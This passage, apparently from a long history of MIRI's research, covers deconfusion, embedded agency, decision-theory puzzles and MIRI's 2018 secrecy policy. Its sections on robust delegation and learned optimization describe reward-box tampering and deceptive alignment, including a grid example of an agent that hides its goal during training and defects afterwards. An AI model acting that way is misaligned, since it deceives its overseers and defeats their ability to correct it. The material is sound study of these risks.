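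Deconfusion resembles conceptual analysis in philosophy, where a philosopher proposes a definition of a concept such as knowledge and tests it against people's judgements about particular cases. But someone trying to deconfuse a topic can abandon the everyday concept if a different one works better. Shimi thought that deconfusion always needs an application, and that the application determines how clear the concept has to be.

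Popular explanation, such as Bostrom's book, passes on concepts that somebody has already worked out. The word "deconfusion" has spread beyond MIRI, and LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page defines it broadly enough to cover any subject.

### Cantor, Faraday and Maxwell

At age 10, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, when subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two collections as equal in size if one can pair off their members with none left over. If eight people push into the front of an infinite queue, everyone else moves back eight places, and the queue still fills the same places. Subtracting infinity doesn't work because the answer depends on which members one removes. If one starts with the whole numbers from 1 up, removing all of them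 leaves nothing, but removing only those above 8 leaves eight.

This example clearly shows what Soares meant, since a student can learn Cantor's definition quickly and stop making the mistake. It is a weaker guide to AI, because a concept of optimisation has to fit machines that people build, while Cantor's definition did not have to describe anything physical. Soares also lists Augustin-Louis Cauchy's firm foundations for calculus as a case of deconfusion, but mathematicians had already used calculus for more than a century and mostly got the right answers despite their confusion about infinitely small quantities.

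Soares's other main example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, in Soares's telling, expressed it in three lines. (Maxwell's 1865 version had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside later condensed.) Soares compared MIRI's current research to Faraday's notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until someone distilled them. He gave this as one reason for keeping research private.

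The comparison with Faraday leaves out that his notes recorded experiments with magnets and coils, which gave Maxwell a large body of facts that his equations had to match. MIRI's researchers had no smarter-than-human AI to experiment on, so anyone who later tried to formalize their intuitions would have much less to check them against.

### The Rocket Alignment Problem

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue on MIRI's website, is set in a world that has aeroplanes and cannons but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, because nobody knows what path it would have to follow. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can simply steer.

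Beth's institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, a joke about MIRI's tiling agents. For a perfectly round Earth with no air, Newton's laws give the necessary speed, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius in metres:

$$v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second}$$

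Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a spaceplane from a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. Her colleagues also spend their time adding up lots of tiny vectors, because they need a way to get from a changing acceleration to a position. They call this problem, which readers can recognise as calculus, "logical undiscreteness", after MIRI's "logical uncertainty".

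Beth wants to raise the chance of a safe landing, which she thinks is now roughly zero, though she does not expect proofs to guarantee one. She also wants ideas precise enough for people to find mistakes in them. When she tells people with vague designs that their rockets will miss, they can always answer that their rockets won't.

An earlier essay version, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, separates this problem from the engineering needed to leave Earth safely and from the choice of a landing site. The dialogue made MIRI's purpose clear to some readers for the first time. One realised that MIRI studied tiling agents because the problem showed that some basic theory was missing, not because it expected future systems to fail in that particular way.

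The dialogue is much weaker as an argument, and one of its defenders said Yudkowsky had not meant it as one. Readers side with Beth because they already know about orbits, but nobody knows whether tiling agents will be as central to alignment as orbits are to rocketry. Engineers can also launch a rocket, watch it miss and try again, whereas MIRI believes a mistake with a superintelligent system could be final. Readers complained that the dialogue leaves this out. With a theory of orbits, a pilot knows to change speed and direction, but a theory of how ideal agents reason might not show designers how to give a system the goal they want.

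Getting to the Moon also took much more than Newton's laws. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* describes chemists who risked losing fingers when they tested fuels, and engineers who needed materials that could survive temperatures from −155 °C to 1,650 °C. In 1800, people might have guessed that both chemistry and the study of orbits would be useful, but it would have been a mistake to abandon either for the other. On this reading, the history of rocketry equally supports theoretical work on alignment and experiments with neural networks.

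### The argument in four premises

The case for deconfusion depends on four claims:

1. People's present concepts of optimisation and goals are too vague.
2. People can build powerful AI without better ones.
3. They need better ones to aim it at the right goals.
4. A small group can find them in time.

Soares offered his own difficulties as evidence for the first claim. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, seems safe even on an implausibly large computer, partly because it reasons about a board rather than the world. But Soares could not say exactly what reasoning about the world is. Ancient people did it without knowing that equations describe the universe. Perhaps they had a small model of reality in their heads, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count as such a model if a chessboard doesn't.

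John Maxwell, a commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), thought MIRI was causing some of its own confusion by using "optimisation" in two senses. In machine learning, the word means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, which often takes quite different algorithms. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain when one process gives rise to the other, which Soares worried could happen. Training is a search for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may pursue goals of its own.

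Soares supported the second claim with the example of evolution, which produced human intelligence without any model of what it was doing. The resulting humans eat ice cream and play video games even when this does nothing to spread their genes. Companies have since trained very capable systems without a theory of agency, which disproves the objection that engineers would need theory to go faster than evolution did.

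The third claim is more doubtful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that it was important for people to stop saying "we could just unplug it", because that confusion was directly about AGI, but he was sceptical of research on rationality in general. He argued that people cannot rely on an imprecise theory for anything two or more steps removed from it. He compared MIRI's researchers to biologists who want to understand evolutionary fitness. He found that subject fascinating, but thought that giving an antidepressant to an animal and seeing what happens was a better way to learn how antidepressants work.

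Another participant replied that natural selection had transformed biology by explaining why organisms have the parts they do, much as learning who wrote a huge, baffling program and why would help someone understand it. A different reply was that people can build flying machines without understanding most of a bird's inner workings, and that the machines can be simpler and more reliable than birds. This suggests that a modest theory might be enough to design an AI that people understand, but it helps less with systems that companies train rather than design part by part. Soares knew this, and one of MIRI's aims in 2018 was to find an alternative to the standard training methods that would be transparent from the start.

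Soares argued that a small group could succeed in time, citing MIRI's earlier results and his reading of history, in which new concepts often come from small communities and spread quickly once they are coherent. This evidence is thin, because histories of science seldom mention small groups that found nothing. Soares also thought some confusions could be resolved only after others, which limits how much extra researchers can speed up the work. Shah thought MIRI was unusually confident that its work would be ready in time to affect real systems. Abram Demski answered that his own view was closer to thinking current ways of building AI were so hopeless that he saw no better path. That view can justify trying the research without giving a reason to expect it to succeed.

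### Realism about rationality

All four claims would be easier to accept if a simple theory of agency existed. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the mindset that makes such a theory seem likely. In Ngo's comparison, a realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation, mass times velocity. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

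Ngo thought this mindset made several of MIRI's ideas seem natural, including an ideal decision theory and the view that contradictory preferences are very bad. He described an argument with a friend who said that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting that 51 is prime. The friend thought that if Ngo were made far more intelligent, such a contradiction would wreck his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a jumble of parts, and that there might be no single correct way to make him smarter. He was sceptical mainly because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy.

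Some critics objected to the comparison with fitness, since biologists define fitness as an organism's expected number of descendants and have studied it mathematically in depth. Ngo answered that the definition gave a way to measure fitness but didn't explain how it arises from an organism's traits. He doubted that a similarly abstract theory of intelligence would help anyone build a safe system.

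Others argued that messy systems can follow simple principles. Computational learning theory, for example, can guarantee how well some algorithms will predict new cases. Ngo accepted this as evidence for realism but pointed out that the theory had not been important to the success of deep learning. One commenter whom Ngo had persuaded added that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. For example, the standard way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A method that takes about *n*<sup>2.8</sup> is more complicated, and one that takes about *n*<sup>2.4</sup> is much more so. The reply was that a simple algorithm is enough for someone who only needs a reasonably fast one. A theory of agency might likewise describe what competent agents have in common without describing the best one.

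Demski thought the dispute was largely beside the point, because even becoming strongly anti-realist about rationality would not much change his mind about the importance of MIRI's research. He and Shah later turned out to have meant different things by anti-realism. Shah had in mind a theory of rationality about as real as a theory of liberalism, while Demski was thinking of something more like population genetics. The wiki page has "something like" in its title because people disagree about what the dispute is.

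Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free" and so thinks that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. His search is much wider than MIRI's, and he has not yet shown that it leads to a simple theory.

### How to tell that deconfusion has happened

Feeling less confused is poor evidence of progress, as Yudkowsky had learned from his 1997 argument, which had seemed sound to him at the time. An idea that resolves a confusion usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it. Soares admitted that in 2018 the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also complained that AI had no journal or conference where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something.

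His best example was logical induction. A few years earlier, he wrote, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, even in principle, and now they could. This change excited him more than any particular theorem in the paper, though he didn't think the question was fully settled.

Logical induction is a good case because outsiders can check the change. It achieves together what earlier methods could achieve only separately. Theorists who were not involved in the original work now build on it, and Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer was enthusiastic. But these results concern uncertainty about mathematics. To count logical induction as progress on alignment, outsiders would also need to see someone use it to design a safer system or predict a failure that others had missed. Soares said that machine learning researchers were not using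 logical induction and that it was not meant for them.

Some researchers doubt that experiments can play this role at all. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, wrote that he works by reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks present models don't show the behaviour he is studying. He compared his work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is in 1936 without running experiments.

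An anonymous critic replied in the LessWrong comments on Altair's essay that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number of similar-looking ones do not, and that people remember Turing but forget the failures. The critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents about future AI if it offers no insight into humans or existing models, which researchers can already study. A commenter called aysja answered that people forget most experiments too, and that many of science's basic concepts, including Einstein's relativity, came from thought experiments. The critic responded that scientists had then tested those ideas against observations and corrected them, and that Altair's method gave him no way to do this.

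The critic is right that a theory needs some outside check, but Turing's case shows that the check need not be an experiment. Around the time of Turing's work, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in ways that looked very different, yet all the definitions covered the same functions. This gave people a strong reason to think they had found the right concept. If researchers starting from different assumptions arrived at equivalent definitions of an agent or of optimisation, that would be similar evidence of deconfusion. So far they have not, and theories such as AIXI and bounded optimality still differ on which agent is best.

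## Embedded agency

Researchers had to identify what confused them about agency before they could resolve it. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant traced most of the problems MIRI had been working on to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They released *Embedded Agency* as a series of hand-drawn posts and as a longer text. A paper followed in early 2019, and they expanded every version in August 2020.

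### The player and the robot

Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, a dualistic agent like AIXI, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, so he can compare the possible sequences of button presses and choose the best. He can keep in mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Emmy is a robot in the real world. She consists of the same stuff as everything around her, and this causes four problems:

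| How Emmy differs from Alexei | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is one more fact about the world, not an input from outside | Decision theory | What does it mean for her to choose the best action? |
| She is smaller than the world | Embedded world-models | How can she form good beliefs about a world she cannot fully describe? |
| She can improve herself or build helpers | Robust delegation | How can she make sure that a more capable successor pursues her goals? |
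| She consists of parts | Subsystem alignment | How can she keep her parts from working against the whole? |

The four problems overlap. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change. The world is much bigger than she is and may contain copies of her, which makes it harder to say what she controls. People are in Emmy's position too. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* includes the example of an agent that accidentally changes itself by dropping a rock on its head.

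### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

An agent that maximises expected utility has to work out what would happen under each action. Suppose Emmy knows her own program well enough to be certain that she won't take action *B*. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given *B* then breaks down:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid B) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and } B)}{P(B)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

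An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

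This looks harmless, but with enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let *A* be the bill it takes and *U* the money it gets, and consider this statement:

$$P:\quad (A = 5 \to U = 5)\;\land\;(A = 10 \to U = 0)$$

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The second half is also true. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
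4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, because the argument only concerns how two short programs work.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proof contains no logical error, but its conclusion is true only because the agent leaves the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Experience would not correct the agent, since it never takes the $10.

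Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. A fairer agent would look for the shortest proof about what each bill is worth and act on it, which here means taking the $10. But if someone replaces the world with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

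Uncertainty does not necessarily solve the problem, though people often suggest it would, since no machine can be sure its hardware will work. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can have the same trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce bad comparisons. Suppose a robot almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect going right to end badly merely because a damaged robot would do other foolish things as well.

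Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each action leads to. This often works, but a rare random act can have different results from a habit. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. If it then began to steal regularly, nobody would hire it. One could also switch to a logic in which a false statement does not imply everything. This might block the third step, but someone would still have to specify what that logic should prove about actions the agent never takes.

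People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something existing theory leaves out. They are not worried that advanced machines will pick the smaller bill.

An embedded agent also has to deal with others who can predict it. "Embedded Agency" gives an example in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half, and she loses 25 cents each time.

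Under updateless decision theory, Alice should keep even a low card hidden, because that is the policy she would have chosen before the draw. However, the theory assumes that her earlier self could foresee every situation she might end up in, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

### Embedded world-models

A learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence toward those that predict well. Many guarantees for such learners assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An embedded agent cannot straightforwardly meet this condition, because a complete description of the world would have to include a complete description of the agent, which would not fit inside the agent.

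Suppose, for example, that a learner believes a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "two thirds" and each tail halves them, so after ten more heads than tails the odds are 1,024 to 1. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. Its predictions will be nearly as good as those of the better hypothesis, but it will never learn that the coin is fair.

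An agent's model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so that no map can be accurate. MIRI's reflective oracles were one way to avoid this kind of contradiction.

Emmy will also need models at several levels of detail, since she can't think about every atom in a chair. These models may contradict each other, and nobody has a good general account of when to switch between them. This problem matters for goals because people value things that exist only in the higher-level models. People can keep their values when physicists change their minds about what matter is, and it would be useful to know how a machine could do the same.

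### Robust delegation

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can design a successor that is more capable than itself but still pursues the original agent's goals. The successor may be a separate machine or the same agent after it has learned more. Demski and Garrabrant treat both as one problem, because to an embedded agent its future self is another part of the environment.

The task is also hard for the successor. A superintelligent system trying to help people might be in a similar position to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense to the adult, and the adult can make it seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way.

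A designer who can't state a goal exactly has to use a proxy, meaning something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, such a relationship tends to break down when someone starts to rely on it for control. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** The proxy is only partly correlated with the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will tend to get less talent than expected.
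- **Causal:** The proxy doesn't cause the goal. Carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
- **Extremal:** The relationship holds in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones, which are the cases a powerful optimiser looks for.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends.

Rewards are a proxy of this sort. If an agent's goal is to get a high output from a box that issues rewards, it has a reason to tamper with the box. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should instead use the current box to score the predicted results of each plan. The current box gives a low score to a plan for tampering with it, so the agent has no reason to tamper. But suppose the agent is trying to satisfy human preferences, and there is a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. The agent could make its job much easier by giving everyone the drug.

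### Subsystem alignment and learned optimization

An agent may have to divide a large task into smaller ones. If it is building a house, it might create a subsystem to design the stairs. A subsystem that optimized only the stairs could spoil the rest of the house, while one that optimized the whole house would have to solve the original task.

Designers can try to get the goals of such parts right. They have less control when they solve a problem by searching through a huge number of possible programs, as companies do when they train neural networks, because the search may find a program that pursues a goal of its own. Yudkowsky had called such programs "optimization daemons". In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) listed a forthcoming paper on the subject, then called "The Inner Alignment Problem", as part of its agent foundations work.

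*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019), which had Garrabrant as one of its five authors, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because nothing inside it is searching; the optimizer was the person who designed it. A training algorithm is a "base optimizer", and if the network it produces also searches for good options, that network is a "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, Demski and Garrabrant adopted this term in 2020 in place of "optimization daemons".

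This creates two alignment problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means ensuring that a mesa-optimizer's own objective matches the training objective. For example, suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent may skilfully head for red objects that aren't doors. The distinction also affects earlier work on corrigibility. Even if someone found a utility function that would make an agent accept correction, a network trained on that function might learn a different goal.

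Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in training only so that training won't change its goal. In their example, an agent makes five runs through a small grid. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training will change its goal to A for good, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both, training ends and it can go to B in the remaining three.

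For this to happen, the system must care about outcomes beyond its next training update, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how likely these conditions were and called their work "still only speculative". Training that favours fast programs might prevent deception, because a deceptive system wastes some computation looking for chances to defect, but training that favours short programs might encourage it, because a deceptive system can look up what its trainers want instead of storing it.

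Tests may not expose such a system. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should print only 1s, where a single 0 would be catastrophic. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable testing schedule is long enough to guarantee safety. This is a worst case in which nobody can understand the program by reading it.

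Deceptive alignment was still disputed in November 2025, when AI Magazine published *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which questions whether it would happen in systems trained to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve agents trained by reward, whereas an imitator's training selects for accurate predictions of what a person would do. Any goal-directed part inside an imitator need not represent the world as lasting beyond the next update, so it has no obvious reason to make long-term plans.

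Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive part could survive training. During training it would only let another part of the network imitate a person without interference, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace it with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that this argument depends partly on the network's design and is not conclusive. They also regard agents trained by reward to plan over the long term as far more dangerous than imitators. Companies now usually train language models first to imitate text and then with rewards, so the argument gives little reassurance about the second stage.

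### What changed from the 2014 agenda

Demski and Garrabrant described their four problems as largely a reorganisation of those in the 2014 agenda. The reading list that Demski and Garrabrant provide puts MIRI's earlier reports under the new headings, roughly as follows:

| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Problem in *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models |
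| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation |
| Error tolerance | Robust delegation |
| Value specification | Robust delegation |
| No separate topic | Subsystem alignment |

The bigger change was in how MIRI explained the work. The 2014 agenda listed topics that would be useful to understand in order to align AI. *Embedded Agency* treats the problems as parts of one mystery, how an agent can exist inside its world. Demski and Garrabrant deliberately approached these questions as intellectual puzzles. They thought that people always looking for a practical result tend to rely on shaky assumptions to get there sooner, while curious people are more likely to check those assumptions.

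In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Other researchers start with a plan for safe AI and try to fix its faults, whereas he wanted to build understanding until the problem looked easier. He quoted a story by Evan Hubinger about a puzzle in which simple robots have to cross any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for cases where they failed, while Garrabrant proved everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution.

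The drawings helped the work reach more people. MIRI (2018) called the series its "new core introductory resource" for agent foundations. One reader said they felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time, and another called the series the friendliest explanation available. Both were readers of a specialist forum, so their comments are weak evidence of how other AI researchers received it.

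### Criticisms and replies

Embeddedness is a useful theme for these problems, but some of them can also arise for an agent outside the world. An agent like Alexei could find that its goal refers to objects that don't exist in a better model. Demski and Garrabrant themselves use AIXI, which is not embedded, to show how an agent might take control of its reward button. Their survey is informal. In 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* set out to prove some of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI.

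A deeper objection concerns the boundary between agent and world. Cohen and Hutter, who do not discuss *Embedded Agency* by name, argue that any model an agent uses to choose actions must have inputs and outputs, because the agent must consider what would happen under actions it won't take. Even a perfect description of the Earth contains only the action it does take. They regard having inputs and outputs as a requirement of acting at all, not a philosophical mistake.

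Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They note that anyone who asks which agent would do best in a given situation has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is "most of the work". They want to know how an agent inside the world can make it well. Garrabrant's later Cartesian frames, which MIRI (2020) presented as a successor to the standard model of agent and environment, let the boundary depend on how one chooses to describe the situation.

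Other critics shared Dewey's doubt that the theory would apply to real systems. One argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction do little to help people understand AlphaGo. Another participant replied that game theory and probability theory had been important in building programs like AlphaGo.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts, which is the argument for deconfusion. But they say they have not tried to make the full case that alignment requires these insights. The five-and-ten problem shows a gap in the theory of choice, but it does not show that developers need to fill that gap.

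When a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency represented, Garrabrant declined to give a figure. He said the research was more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off, and that it might hold up better than other work if the field changed a lot. AI has since advanced quickly, which by his reasoning makes the research less likely to help in time.

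## Research kept private by default and the end of that policy

*Embedded Agency* was the public part of MIRI's research in 2018. MIRI's leaders were most excited about other projects, which they had begun in 2017 and did not publish. In November 2018, Soares described the aims of these projects in general terms and announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private.

### What MIRI was trying to build

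Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program measures how wrong the network's answers are, slightly changes the numbers inside the network to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The method works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody decides what the individual numbers will mean, so it is hard to find out how the finished network reaches its answers. MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal, though it could be slower and harder to use. Soares thought an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

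MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that it could make very transparent. Early AI programs had been fairly transparent because programmers wrote their symbols and rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to that approach. It also wanted to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested with software before. Soares hoped the work would help show whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

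The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who had started an earlier version of the work around 2015. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that gives every part of a program a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and rejects programs whose types don't fit together. This lets researchers quickly find out whether an idea is consistent enough to write as code. The check is useful, but an idea can pass it and still have nothing to do with alignment.

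MIRI did not publish the technical content of these projects. While working on them, Soares also found a solution to the original version of an older problem, tiling agents, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In its review of 2018, MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming.

Outsiders could only guess how the new foundation might work. In the discussion of Bensinger's post about the projects, one reader argued that any program able to recognise cats would be complicated, whatever its design. The reader suggested that designers could perhaps build it from small, reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, but doubted that people would understand even that program. The reader also could not tell what "designed for transparency" meant in practice.

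Before these projects, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could also use good engineers. Soares wanted people at the level of a top Google programmer and did not require a doctorate or machine learning experience. MIRI aimed to add ten researchers by the end of 2019. Its review of 2018 reported three so far, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and predicted six to eight. MIRI also ran eight workshops for computer scientists that year, and one participant joined the staff full-time. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, compared with a budget of $2.1 million in 2017.

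### The policy and its exceptions

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would be public by default, though he would still check it for possible harms before publishing. He thought it was important to collaborate with other safety researchers and the machine learning community. One supporter of the policy replied that a research programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone in it thought it obviously should be.

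A good deal of agent foundations work also stayed public, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's work with Alex Appel on agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. But in December 2020 MIRI said that most of its other research programmes were also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

### Soares's reasons

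Soares said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not trying to prove that any rational person in his position would make it. He gave five main reasons.

The first reason for keeping research private was that MIRI was in a hurry, and Soares thought its researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to write for a wide audience or defend their intuitions. Many other people concerned about AI were already working on outreach, so he thought MIRI could contribute more by working directly on alignment.

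He also thought outsiders would gain little from half-finished ideas. Most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it was excited about something like logical induction, and even readers of its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He preferred to wait until the ideas were clear enough to explain.

A third reason was that secrecy helped researchers think. In Soares's experience, and by other researchers' reports, people held back from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous because they would first have to work out the possible consequences. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew ideas would stay confidential, researchers said they could think more freely. These reports describe how the work felt, and MIRI published nothing from the new projects that would let outsiders check whether the research also improved.

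Keeping research private also let MIRI decide later which results to release, and share some with a few trusted groups first. Soares admitted that waiting would leave other people less time to build on the results, and that they might waste effort rediscovering them.

The last reason was that research on alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain when this could happen.

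### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Computers usually round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can build up without the user noticing. Interval arithmetic guards against this by working with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a number is somewhere between 16 and 25, its square root is between 4 and 5:

$$\sqrt{[16,\,25]} = [4,\,5]$$

Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations faster. Its only advantage is a guarantee about the size of the error, so someone could discover this new way of doing arithmetic without helping anyone build a more powerful AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

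Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms. This is true even though the theory can't identify pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can write software that does so without thinking much about probability. A good theory of how to aim an optimiser might likewise lead people to new kinds of AI, including people who don't care about alignment.

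On this view, an insight is fairly safe to publish if it only helps people check systems they can already build, and riskier if it helps them understand how intelligent systems work in general. MIRI wanted its research to provide that general understanding, so it had more reason to worry than people who designed safety tests. But MIRI could not tell in advance which insights would be dangerous, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

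The risk also depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people built it. Soares thought this was plausible but did not want a policy that was safe only in that case. AI has since advanced quickly through deep learning, so by his reasoning the secrecy probably prevented less harm than it might have. The theories MIRI had already published were also weak evidence that publishing was dangerous, since machine learning researchers were not using them.

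### What the policy cost

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to find and evaluate new researchers, and it would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. Potential donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting. Secrecy would also take effort and cause social problems. MIRI meant to reduce the effect on recruitment, but Soares expected it to suffer most of the other drawbacks in full. He was less worried about slowing down outside researchers, although he accepted that MIRI would lose some collaboration with those who cared about the same problems. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably.

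The November 2018 Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it was useful for an organisation to try the policy, if only because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI itself expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

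Readers of Bensinger's post were divided. One considered the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation that only wanted to make progress on the problem. A student planning a dissertation on corrigibility and mild optimisation thought it would be frustrating to repeat MIRI's private work. Another reader worried about people who might join MIRI in five years, because they would normally learn to think about these problems by reading its research, and even rough notes would help them.

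The policy also made MIRI's progress harder to judge. At the start of 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area of agent foundations, on MIRI's usual scale of 1 to 5. He later rated the work that MIRI had published:

| Area | Prediction for 2018 | Rating of published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
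| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and that the ratings did not represent its overall progress. Outsiders could not tell how much of the shortfall in the ratings was due to slow research and how much to secrecy. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not predict what it would make public.

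### Jessica Taylor's memoir

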